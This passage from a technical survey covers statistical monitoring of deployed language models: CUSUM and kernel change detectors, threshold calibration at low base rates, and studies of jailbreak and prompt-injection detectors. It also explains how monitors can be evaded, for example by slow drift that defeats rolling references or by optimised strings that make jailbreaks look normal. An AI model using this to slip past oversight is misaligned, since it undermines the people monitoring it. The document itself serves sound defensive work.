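For a given run length, the monitor detects a shift fastest when the constant *k* is half the size of that shift. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a lasting shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 140 days to detect, because the sum still tends to fall. An increase in variability can also trigger an alarm, even if the mean stays the same. In one of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation shortened the average time to an alarm from 200 observations to about 15.

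The sum also helps to date the change. Bourazas estimates that the shift began just after *S*(*t*) was last zero, and investigators can compare that date with the record of software releases.

Itkin applied cumulative sums at a much finer scale, to find the token at which a model starts to hallucinate. The test used 2,700 responses and 33 measurements per token, such as text statistics and token probabilities. With a false alarm about every 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. A cumulative sum that assumed normal distributions took 41 tokens. A recurrent network, which learns how to accumulate evidence, took 11 to 13, but only for the hallucinations it detected, and every method missed more than two-thirds of hallucinations. Once Itkin accounted for the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A method can therefore have a short average delay and still miss most hallucinations.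 Most of the network's advantage over a simple linear score came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence over time.

### Weekly cycles and related requests

The run lengths above assume that normal days are independent and share the same mean, but live traffic violates both assumptions. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports daily and weekly cycles that persisted for a year, on top of longer changes in volume and in the mix of models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes request volumes that are lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m., with concentrated weekday bursts that probably come from automated jobs. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) suggests that changes in server load could also make a model's performance vary with the time of day.

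Suppose weekend scores normally lie three standard deviations above weekday scores. If the operator standardises every day against weekdays, Saturday and Sunday each add 2.5 to the sum, and the monitor may raise an alarm every weekend. Standardising each day against past days of the same kind removes the cycle:

*z*(*t*) = (today's score − mean for this kind of day) / standard deviation for this kind of day

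However, the retailer's four-week reference sample contains only four Mondays. A mean estimated from four days has a standard error of half a standard deviation, which is as large as *k*. Grouping days into weekdays and weekends lowers the error to about 0.22 standard deviations for weekdays and 0.35 for weekends.

Even a small error in the estimated mean matters, because a cumulative sum adds the same error every day. If the estimate is 0.19 standard deviations too low, a typical error with 28 days of data, the average run length falls from about 940 days to about 210. Operators can keep refining the estimate during the first months of monitoring, or use a higher *h* until they have more data.

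Dependence between days has a similar effect. In an example from Bourazas, half of each day's deviation carries over to the next day, and the average run length falls from 200 to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each day's score from the previous ones and monitor the prediction errors. This restores the run length but weakens the signal, because the predictions soon adapt to a lasting shift. With the same carry-over, a shift of one standard deviation in the scores becomes only about 0.58 standard deviations in the prediction errors.

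Requests from the same user cause much of this dependence. Users return to the same task for days, and programs submit many similar requests at once, which *ServeGen* (2025) gives as a likely cause of bursts in general-purpose traffic. Suppose 100 accounts each send 100 requests in a day, and the drift scores of two requests from the same account have a correlation of 0.1. The 10,000 requests then determine the day's mean only as precisely as

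10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 917

independent requests would. An operator who calculates the standard deviation as if all 10,000 were independent will underestimate it by a factor of 3.3. It is safer to measure how much whole normal days differ from one another.

Averaging the scores within each account first, and then across accounts, keeps one busy account from dominating the daily average, but it also hides problems confined to one account. To catch a single attacker, operators can keep a separate cumulative sum for each account. Thousands of sums produce far more false alarms than one, so each needs a much higher threshold.

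Xie proposes handling dependence more generally, by looking for a change in how each score depends on the past rather than in the scores alone. In practice, operators can set *h* by replaying normal traffic in its original order. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this kind of calibration for five detectors, including the cumulative sum, on streams of conversation turns. The procedure uses only streams without drift, and picks the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of them with an alarm below a set limit. Replaying traffic also accounts for overlapping windows. If each score averages the last 20 turns, consecutive scores share 19 of them, so the standard formulas would give far too low a threshold.

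### Kernel monitors that update with every request

A daily score delays every alarm until the end of the day and requires the operator to choose the window length in advance. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun's method, which uses random sines and cosines to reduce the computation needed for the MMD, avoids both problems. After each new request, it compares the most recent 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on requests with all earlier ones. Short windows react quickly to large changes, and long windows can detect small ones. Because the window sizes double, the method needs only about 20 comparisons per new request after a million requests.

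For a window of *n* requests and *m* earlier ones, the monitor raises an alarm when

√(*mn* / (*m* + *n*)) × MMD > *λ*

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun prove that the following threshold gives an average run length of at least *γ* requests, whatever the distribution of normal traffic:

*λ* = √2 + √(2 ln(4*γ* log₂(2*γ*)))

The threshold is about 6.0 for a run length of 1,000 requests and only about 7.5 for a million. They also prove that, with a slightly different threshold that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the delay is at most proportional to 1/MMD², apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can do much better in the worst case. By the dilution law, a problem that affects half as much of the traffic therefore takes about four times as many requests to detect.

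The method compares the stream with its own past, so it needs no reference sample, but a problem present from the first day will look normal. The proofs also assume independent requests and a single abrupt change, so weekly cycles would trigger alarms unless the operator removed them first.

Jiang and Bodenham (2026), in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, replace the set of windows with one running average that gradually forgets old requests. Each request becomes a list *y* of sines and cosines, and the monitor updates two totals:

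*M*(*t*) = *λ*(*t* − 1) *M*(*t* − 1) + *y*(*t*)

*W*(*t*) = *λ*(*t* − 1) *W*(*t* − 1) + 1

The running average is *M*/*W*. Here *λ* is a forgetting factor, not a threshold. A constant factor of 0.999 gives the average a memory of roughly 1,000 requests. The monitor adjusts the factor as requests arrive, lowering it when a shorter memory would have brought the running average closer to the new requests. It raises an alarm when the squared length of the running average leaves its normal range.

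Jiang and Bodenham compared the two methods on simulated data with 20 coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before the change. They set both methods to an average run length of about 500 observations.

| Change in every coordinate | Delay, adaptive forgetting | Delay, doubling windows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises to 1 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Mean falls to −4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Variance falls to 0.3 | 12.7 | 25.0 |
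| Variance rises to 2.5 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

The doubling windows were faster in three of these four cases, but they raised a false alarm before the change in 9% to 11% of runs, compared with 5% to 7% for adaptive forgetting. Adaptive forgetting was also more consistent across a wider set of simulations. The changes in these four cases are much larger than most an operator would look for. Raising all 20 means by one standard deviation moves the centre of the data by about 4.5 standard deviations, and every observation after the change comes from the new distribution.

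Adaptive forgetting has weaker guarantees. The proofs assume forgetting factors chosen in advance, but the factors used in practice depend on the data, so Jiang and Bodenham set the thresholds by simulation. The squared length also discards information. With a Gaussian kernel, it measures how similar recent requests are to one another, so shifting all traffic by the same amount doesn't change its long-run value. The monitor can detect such a shift only while its average still mixes requests from before and after it.

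### Confidence sequences and risk control

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated with each observation, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is 95%. An operator can therefore check it after every request and stop at any moment without inflating the error rate, but the intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones.

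*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method that builds one confidence sequence forwards from the start of the data and another backwards from the latest observation, and signals a change when the two no longer overlap. One application monitors a model's average error, so it alerts the operator only to harmful changes. The expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in error. However, someone must keep finding out which of the model's answers were wrong.

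*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler approach called risk control. A separate verifier model scores a response for safety as it is generated, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers set the threshold using labeled past responses, counting a safe response as a false alarm if its score fell below the threshold at any step. The false alarm rate therefore already accounted for repeated checks within a response.

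Suppose the operator has *n* safe calibration responses and will accept false alarms on a share *ε* of safe responses. The operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(number of calibration responses flagged + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

With 999 safe responses and *ε* = 0.05, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter version keeps the rate at or below 5% for all but a small share of calibration samples, but it misses more problems.

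Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with monitors that accumulate statistical evidence at each step and, like confidence sequences, are designed for continuous checking. In one experiment, they used the monitors to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B. When the simple thresholds correctly raised an alarm, they did so about halfway through the solution. The monitors that accumulate evidence caught somewhat more of the wrong solutions but raised the alarm much later, and one of them exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral-7B at the two strictest settings.

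The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of monitor. Detection was close to 100% on a set of harmful responses that the verifier was specifically trained for. With a general safety classifier as the verifier, detection stayed below 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, lowered detection from over 90% to about 50% at a false-positive rate near 30%.

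Risk control would work equally well with a drift score, but its guarantee holds only while new traffic resembles the calibration sample. Once normal traffic drifts, the false-positive rate can rise above the limit without anyone noticing. Operators who rely on a threshold set this way still need a cumulative sum or a similar monitor to know when to recalibrate.

### Traffic that switches between normal states

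Some services have several normal states. The retailer's assistant might handle conversations by day, a partner's batch of automated requests at night, and a different mix during sales. A change detector raises an alarm at every switch between states, while a single reference distribution covering all of them may be too broad for detecting anything new.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, developed a detector for this situation. Their known states were jailbreak methods rather than kinds of normal traffic, but the procedure is the same for both:

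1. For each known state, fit a mean and a covariance matrix to the model's activations, reduced to at most 32 principal components.
2. Measure a new request's Mahalanobis distance from each state.
3. Convert each distance into a *p*-value by counting how many calibration requests from that state lie at least as far away. If 3 of 99 do, the *p*-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04.
4. Take −ln *p* as the evidence against that state, which is 3.2 in this case. A request that belongs to the state gives about 1 on average.
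5. Average the evidence against each state over the last ten requests, and keep the smallest average.
6. Raise an alarm when this smallest average reaches the threshold three times in a row.

The *p*-value in step 3 is a conformal *p*-value, which is valid whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the calibration requests are representative. Because step 5 takes the smallest average, the monitor raises no alarm as long as one known state explains the recent traffic.

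A switch between two known states can still cause a false alarm, because the monitor compares the whole window with one state at a time. Suppose requests from state A give evidence of 1 against A and 4 against B, and the reverse holds for requests from B. When the window contains five of each, the average is 2.5 against both states, which is above the threshold of about 2.4 in one of the experiments. With four from A and six from B, the average against B is only 2.2. Only one window therefore crosses the threshold, and the rule of three prevents an alarm. If the states were further apart, with evidence of 6 instead of 4, five windows in a row would cross the threshold and trigger an alarm. Twelve requests after the switch, the old state no longer affects the decision.

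Qian and colleagues tested the detector with eleven jailbreak methods and four models, treating each method in turn as unknown. The detector raised no alarms on 1,835 streams from a single known method, and raised alarms on only 0.6% of streams that switched between known methods. It detected 45.8% of switches to an unknown method. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8% and raised fewer false alarms at switches between known methods, but old traffic can influence its decisions long after a switch. Detection correlated very strongly (0.98) with the unknown method's distance from the nearest known one.

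Each of these streams came from one source at a time, whereas live traffic mixes many users. An operator could apply the procedure to hourly windows, with states such as "weekday afternoon" and "batch job running". The rule of three and the ten-window average would then take hours rather than seconds to respond. Having few past examples of a state also limits how small the *p*-value can be. With 50 calibration hours, it can't be below 1/51.

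### Slow drift and the choice of reference

A rolling reference, such as the previous 30 days, adapts to changes in normal traffic but can also hide a slow harmful change. Suppose a problem raises the daily drift score by 0.02 standard deviations a day. The 30-day mean lags 15.5 days behind, so each day's score averages only 0.31 standard deviations above it. This is less than *k* = 0.5, so the cumulative sum keeps falling back towards zero. After a year, the score has risen by 7.3 standard deviations, and the monitor may never have raised an alarm. With a fixed reference, the score is more than 0.5 standard deviations above the reference after 25 days, and the sum reaches 5 by about day 47.

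*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves a general version of this result. After a sudden and lasting shift, a monitor with a rolling reference of length *w* has only *w* steps to detect it. After that, the reference consists entirely of shifted data, and alarms are no more likely than before the shift. An attacker who moves slowly enough can therefore cause a large total change with almost no extra risk of detection. A monitor with a fixed reference detects the slow attack but also raises alarms whenever the system changes for legitimate reasons. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid both failures against every attacker.

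*Q-TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor for attacks on quantum communication that uses both a rolling reference and a fixed one. The rolling reference cancels slow, harmless drift, and the fixed one eventually detects attacks that build up too slowly for the rolling one to catch. An alarm from the rolling reference suggests a recent, abrupt change, while an alarm from the fixed reference alone suggests a gradual change over weeks. In the second case, a person has to decide whether to accept the new traffic as normal.

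Another option is to stop updating the reference when something seems wrong. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) describes a baseline, in a different kind of learning system, that updates only while recent values stay close to it. During a sustained drift the baseline freezes, so the gap between it and recent values remains visible. This works less well when the drift is very slow. In the example above, the gap is 0.31 standard deviations, but the mean of ten normal days varies by about 0.32. A margin narrow enough to freeze the baseline during this drift would also often freeze it by chance.

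The same weakness affects scheduled renewals, such as the retailer's monthly review. If reviewers compare each new reference only with the previous month's, they may approve twelve small changes that add up to a large one. They should also compare each new reference with the oldest sample they have kept from the same model weights.

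## Setting alarm thresholds when real problems are rare

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, and 10 of them contain a real problem. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% raises an alarm on 8 of the 10 problems and on about 10,000 normal conversations. Only about one alarm in 1,250 is real. A reviewer who reads 50 alarms a day would need about 200 days to read them all and would find a real problem about once every 25 days.

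The base rate is the share of all cases that are real problems, which is 10 in a million here. Precision is the share of alarms that are real problems:

precision = *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

where *b* is the base rate. Half of the alarms are real when true and false alarms are equally common, which requires an FPR of about *b* × TPR, or 8 in a million.

| FPR | False alarms per million conversations | Precision at a TPR of 80% |
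|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 44% |
| 0.0008% | 8 | 50% |

Raising the TPR helps much less. At an FPR of 1%, catching all 10 problems instead of 8 would raise precision only from 0.08% to 0.10%.

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusive record, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms at that precision, even if there were few enough to investigate.

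Operators of language models rarely know their base rate, but it can be very low. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding-agent runs over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs, although the count leaves out any problems the monitor missed.

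A deployed system can reach a low alarm rate by checking suspicious cases a second time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a probe on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and sent the 5.5% of exchanges with high scores to a stronger classifier. The combined system flagged 0.05% of traffic. At a base rate of 10 real problems per million exchanges, at most 2% of those flags could be correct.

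Another way to choose a threshold is to minimise the expected cost per case:

cost = *b* × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − *b*) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a weighted sum of this kind for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because attacks are rare, they weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, this weighting still means treating one missed attack as roughly as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

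### Why an estimated threshold is uncertain

A threshold set from the calibration sample is an empirical quantile. For an FPR of 0.1%, it is roughly the tenth-highest of 10,000 normal scores. Because it depends on a few extreme cases, another calibration sample from the same traffic would give a different threshold. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the true FPR of a threshold at the *r*-th highest of *m* scores follows a Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1) distribution with mean *r*/(*m* + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores. The table shows how far the true FPR can lie from a target of 0.1%.

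| Normal cases | Threshold | True FPR in 95% of calibration samples | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest score | 0.0025% to 0.37% | 25 to 3,700 |
| 10,000 | Tenth-highest | 0.048% to 0.17% | 480 to 1,700 |
| 100,000 | Hundredth-highest | 0.081% to 0.12% | 810 to 1,200 |

The stricter version of risk control keeps the true FPR below the limit for a chosen share of possible calibration samples, such as 95%. With 10,000 normal cases and a limit of 0.1%, it moves the threshold from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest, and the average FPR falls to 0.05%. Schirmer and colleagues recommend this version when a single safety failure is very harmful and calibration data are plentiful.

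### How many normal cases a budget requires

For very low budgets, even the highest calibration score may not be a strict enough threshold. Let *α* be the largest acceptable FPR and *δ* the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The highest score is too low a threshold if all *m* normal cases happen to fall outside the top *α* of the distribution. Each case does so with probability 1 − *α*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *α*)^*m*. Requiring this to be at most *δ* gives

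*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

For *δ* = 5%, this is close to 3/*α*. Controlling the FPR only on average over calibration samples takes about a third as many cases.

| Largest acceptable FPR | Normal cases for control on average | Normal cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 8 in a million | 124,999 | about 374,000 |

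These are minimum numbers, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect problems. At the minimum, the threshold also depends on a single case, the one with the highest score in the calibration sample. If that case is an unnoticed problem, the monitor will miss every later problem that scores no higher.

The bound doesn't depend on how the score works, so it applies to drift scores as well as probes. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, used the same reasoning for three detectors of manufacturing defects in images, including one based on Mahalanobis distance. With 150 normal images and a 10% limit on the FPR, the threshold was the ninth-highest score. The average FPR on fresh normal images was between 4.8% and 6.8% across detectors and image types. On another dataset, one calibration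 sample led to an FPR of 12.3%. A 95% guarantee allows the FPR to exceed the limit for up to 5% of calibration samples.

One of Deng's detectors had an average AUROC of 0.974, which changed by only about 0.006 across three splits of the data, but the share of small defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

Tied scores also make thresholds hard to set. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate the probability that an email was phishing. It gave only 11 different values, which left few places to put a threshold. A threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms on one set of emails gave 4% on another. Choosing the threshold by rank among 2,000 legitimate emails lowered the false alarm rate to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Mahalanobis distances rarely tie, but a drift score that counts newly active features often would.

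These guarantees weaken when normal traffic drifts away from the calibration sample. According to Bista and colleagues, if the two distributions differ by at most *ε* in the probability they give to any set of cases, the FPR can exceed its limit by up to *ε*. Suppose a new, harmless use of the service accounts for 0.01% of conversations, and all of them score above the alarm threshold. They add 100 false alarms per million conversations, which would hardly matter with an FPR limit of 1% but is more than twelve times a limit of 8 in a million.

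### Choosing the alarm unit

An FPR means little until the operator decides what counts as one case. The alarm unit is the thing on which the operator counts one false alarm, such as a request, a conversation or an agent's whole task. If a task gives the monitor *n* independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability *p*, then

FPR per task = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chances per task, each with an FPR of 5% | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
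|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR per task | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

In practice, scores from the same task are related. With ten chances of a false alarm per task, the FPR per task could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always coincide, to 50%, if they never do. The operator can't work out where in this range it lies from the FPR per request alone, however many requests they test.

The remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks, as Schirmer and colleagues did on whole responses. The operator sets the threshold from the highest score in each normal task, so each task counts as one calibration case. A sample of 3,000 requests from 300 tasks therefore supports a limit of 1% per task, but not 0.1%.

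The unit also changes the base rate. If a million requests belong to 100,000 tasks, and 10 tasks contain a problem, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 tasks. An FPR of 1% per task then gives about 1,000 false alarms, compared with about 10,000 at the same rate per request.

Long inputs have the same effect as long tasks. Kramár and colleagues chose every threshold using only short prompts, then tested the probes on short prompts and on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

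| How the probe combines token scores | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Adds up the highest scores from 20 detectors | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The first two rows show the trade-off between diluting a short anomaly and giving long prompts too many chances to score highly. The probes also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they combined scores. An operator can reduce false alarms on long prompts by setting separate thresholds for short and long inputs.

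### Four activation monitors at fixed thresholds

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined whether activation monitors with a high AUROC still work once an operator has to fix a threshold. The audit covered four tasks:

- **High-stakes requests:** recognising from the input that a request involves high stakes.
- **Refusals:** predicting, before Llama-3.2-3B responds, whether it will refuse.
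- **Prompt injection:** predicting whether an agent that has just read a malicious instruction in a tool's output will carry it out. The test uses AgentDojo, a simulated workplace.
- **Web tasks:** predicting whether an agent working in a browser will fail its task.

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used only text and other visible information, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. Gao set the thresholds on calibration data before looking at the test results, aiming to keep the false positive rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence.

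| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Actual FPR | Caught, 10% limit | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Visible information | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% | 67% | 5.0% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% | 65% | 2.0% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | Visible information | 0.899 | 61% | 4.7% | 74% | 11.8% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 72% | 1.8% | 78% | 8.7% |
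| | Both | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Prompt injection | Visible information | 0.786 | 5% | 2.7% | 58% | 20.0% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |

Activations were useful in the first two tasks. For high-stakes requests, adding them to the visible information raised the AUROC by only 0.017, but raised detection at the 5% FPR limit from 38% to 64%. These monitors missed some cases because they had too little calibration data. With 69 normal requests, the only threshold that satisfied the limit was the highest score, so the actual FPR was far below 5%.

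The refusal test was flawed because 207 of its 969 requests also appeared in the monitors' training data. On the other 762, the activation probe still caught 71% at the 5% limit.

Results were much worse for prompt injection. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted alarms per case. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any attempt that carried out the malicious instruction scored above it. Another probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. Of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit.

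A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect nothing, because the threshold depends only on the highest normal scores. Suppose 2 of 100 normal cases score above every problem, and the other 98 score below every problem. The AUROC is 0.98. With 100 normal cases, Gao's procedure sets the threshold for the 5% limit at the second-highest normal score, which would catch no problems. For the 10% limit it uses the fifth-highest, which would catch all of them.

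At the 10% limit, the main prompt-injection monitors raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of 75 cases (19% to 20%). Gao calculated that the probability of at least 14 false alarms by chance was about 0.2%, even allowing for uncertainty in the threshold. The test cases must therefore have differed from the calibration cases, which came from different user tasks. At the 5% limit, every detection came from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, as did both false alarms from the text-based monitor. That monitor's false positive rate was 14.3% in the Slack workspace and 2.7% overall.

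The number of attempts per case also made a large difference. When Gao recalibrated the text-based monitor for one attempt per case, the monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% limit. It caught 19% with three attempts and 5% with ten. More attempts give normal cases more chances to produce a high score, which raises the threshold. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 14 to 38 unsafe cases.

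In the web test, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but calibration had only 23 independent normal cases. The bound requires 29 to limit the FPR to 10% and 59 to limit it to 5%, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as an FPR of zero would have been misleading, since the monitor could not have caught any real problems.

Gao also trained the refusal probe specifically to separate cases at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

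All of Gao's activation monitors are probes trained on labelled examples, so their detection rates don't predict how well a drift score would detect problems. The calibration results also apply to drift scores, because a threshold depends only on the scores of normal cases. 23 calibration cases would also be too few for a drift score, and a drift score calibrated on the wrong tasks could also exceed its false-alarm limit.

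Fixing the FPR also makes comparisons between monitors fairer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared probes on 15 models with the models' own refusals. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Probes on the last token before the response caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. Much of that gain came from the model's tendency to refuse, so these probes offer limited protection against requests the model would answer.

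### Curated prompts and real users

A common shortcut is to calibrate alarm thresholds on a public collection of tidy, harmless instructions. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested how monitors calibrated this way perform on prompts from real users, using five jailbreak detectors on four models and twelve families of attack.

MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) is the detector most like a drift score. It keeps 800 harmless and 800 malicious example prompts. At each layer, it ranks these examples by their distance from a new prompt and records how the two kinds are interleaved. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, then scores how far this pattern across layers departs from the patterns of harmless prompts. MTK therefore measures deviation from normal, but it needs malicious examples to compute the pattern it scores.

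The other detectors were a linear probe, GradSafe (which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts), HiddenDetect (which checks the activations for signs of refusal), and, as a baseline, a perplexity score (which measures how improbable the text is).

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

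| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most of these rates are higher. At MTK's rate on Mistral, a million harmless conversations would produce 272,000 false alarms instead of the intended 50,000. Thresholds set on Dolly also produced false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts.

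The cause was the kind of prompt, since samples of 200 ToxicChat prompts gave MTK a lower FPR than samples of 200 Dolly prompts. Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, the harmless reference examples also included other Dolly prompts, which may have made the calibration prompts look especially typical. Keeping the reference and calibration samples separate is therefore not enough if both come from a source that differs from live traffic.

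This result probably applies to drift scores at least as strongly as to probes, because misspelled, rambling or multilingual prompts differ from the normal data of a monitor calibrated on tidy English instructions.

### Detection after recalibration

Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered the average detection rate across the attack families, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The earlier detection rates had depended on a threshold that flagged many ordinary users.

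The averages hide large differences between families. The SAA attack puts a request in a template and adds an optimised string of characters. On Llama-3, MTK caught only 0.2% of SAA prompts, even though its AUROC for them was 0.918. On Mistral, it caught all the SAA prompts but only 10.8% of those from AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates, despite an AUROC of 0.925 for AutoDAN.

The original SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a new set with 850 different requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts. It caught 96.9% when the researchers removed the optimised string, so the string made the prompts look more normal to MTK.

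A small change in the threshold can sometimes greatly change the detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at an actual FPR of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. The scores of these near-identical prompts lie close together, so a small change can move the threshold from one side of almost all of them to the other. An operator who sets the threshold from a small calibration sample can't control which side of the cluster it falls on.

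Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a stricter limit of 1%, again setting thresholds on real users' prompts. The table shows average detection across the twelve attack families.

| Model | MTK, AUROC | MTK, 1% limit | MTK, 5% limit | Probe, AUROC | Probe, 1% limit | Probe, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
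| Mistral | 0.943 | 16.0% | 60.8% | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 36.9% | 55.4% | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK had the higher AUROC but caught far fewer attacks than the probe at the 1% limit. Perplexity on Llama-2 is an even clearer example, because its AUROC was only 0.574, not far above chance, yet it caught 17.1% of attacks at the 1% limit, more than MTK did. It detected every SAA prompt, because the optimised strings are very improbable text, but it detected few of the fluent attacks.

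Even the 1% limit is more than a thousand times looser than the 8 in a million that would make half of the alarms real in the opening example. Tehabsim and colleagues had 500 normal test prompts, and measuring a rate that low would take hundreds of thousands. Their results don't show how many attacks these detectors would catch at that rate, but the steep fall in detection between 5% and 1% suggests they would catch very few attacks of most kinds.

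### How reference data change what the monitor catches

Choices other than the threshold also affect detection. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with SAA-style prompts, then recalibrated to the same 5% limit. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each figure is the average of three versions of the example set.

| Model | SAA caught, original examples | SAA caught, ordinary replacements | SAA caught, SAA-style replacements | Other attacks caught, original | Other attacks caught, SAA-style |
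|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On three models, the new examples made SAA much easier to detect but other attacks somewhat harder. On Mistral, they made SAA harder to detect and everything else much harder. An operator who adds examples after an incident should therefore retest the monitor on every kind of problem it is meant to catch.

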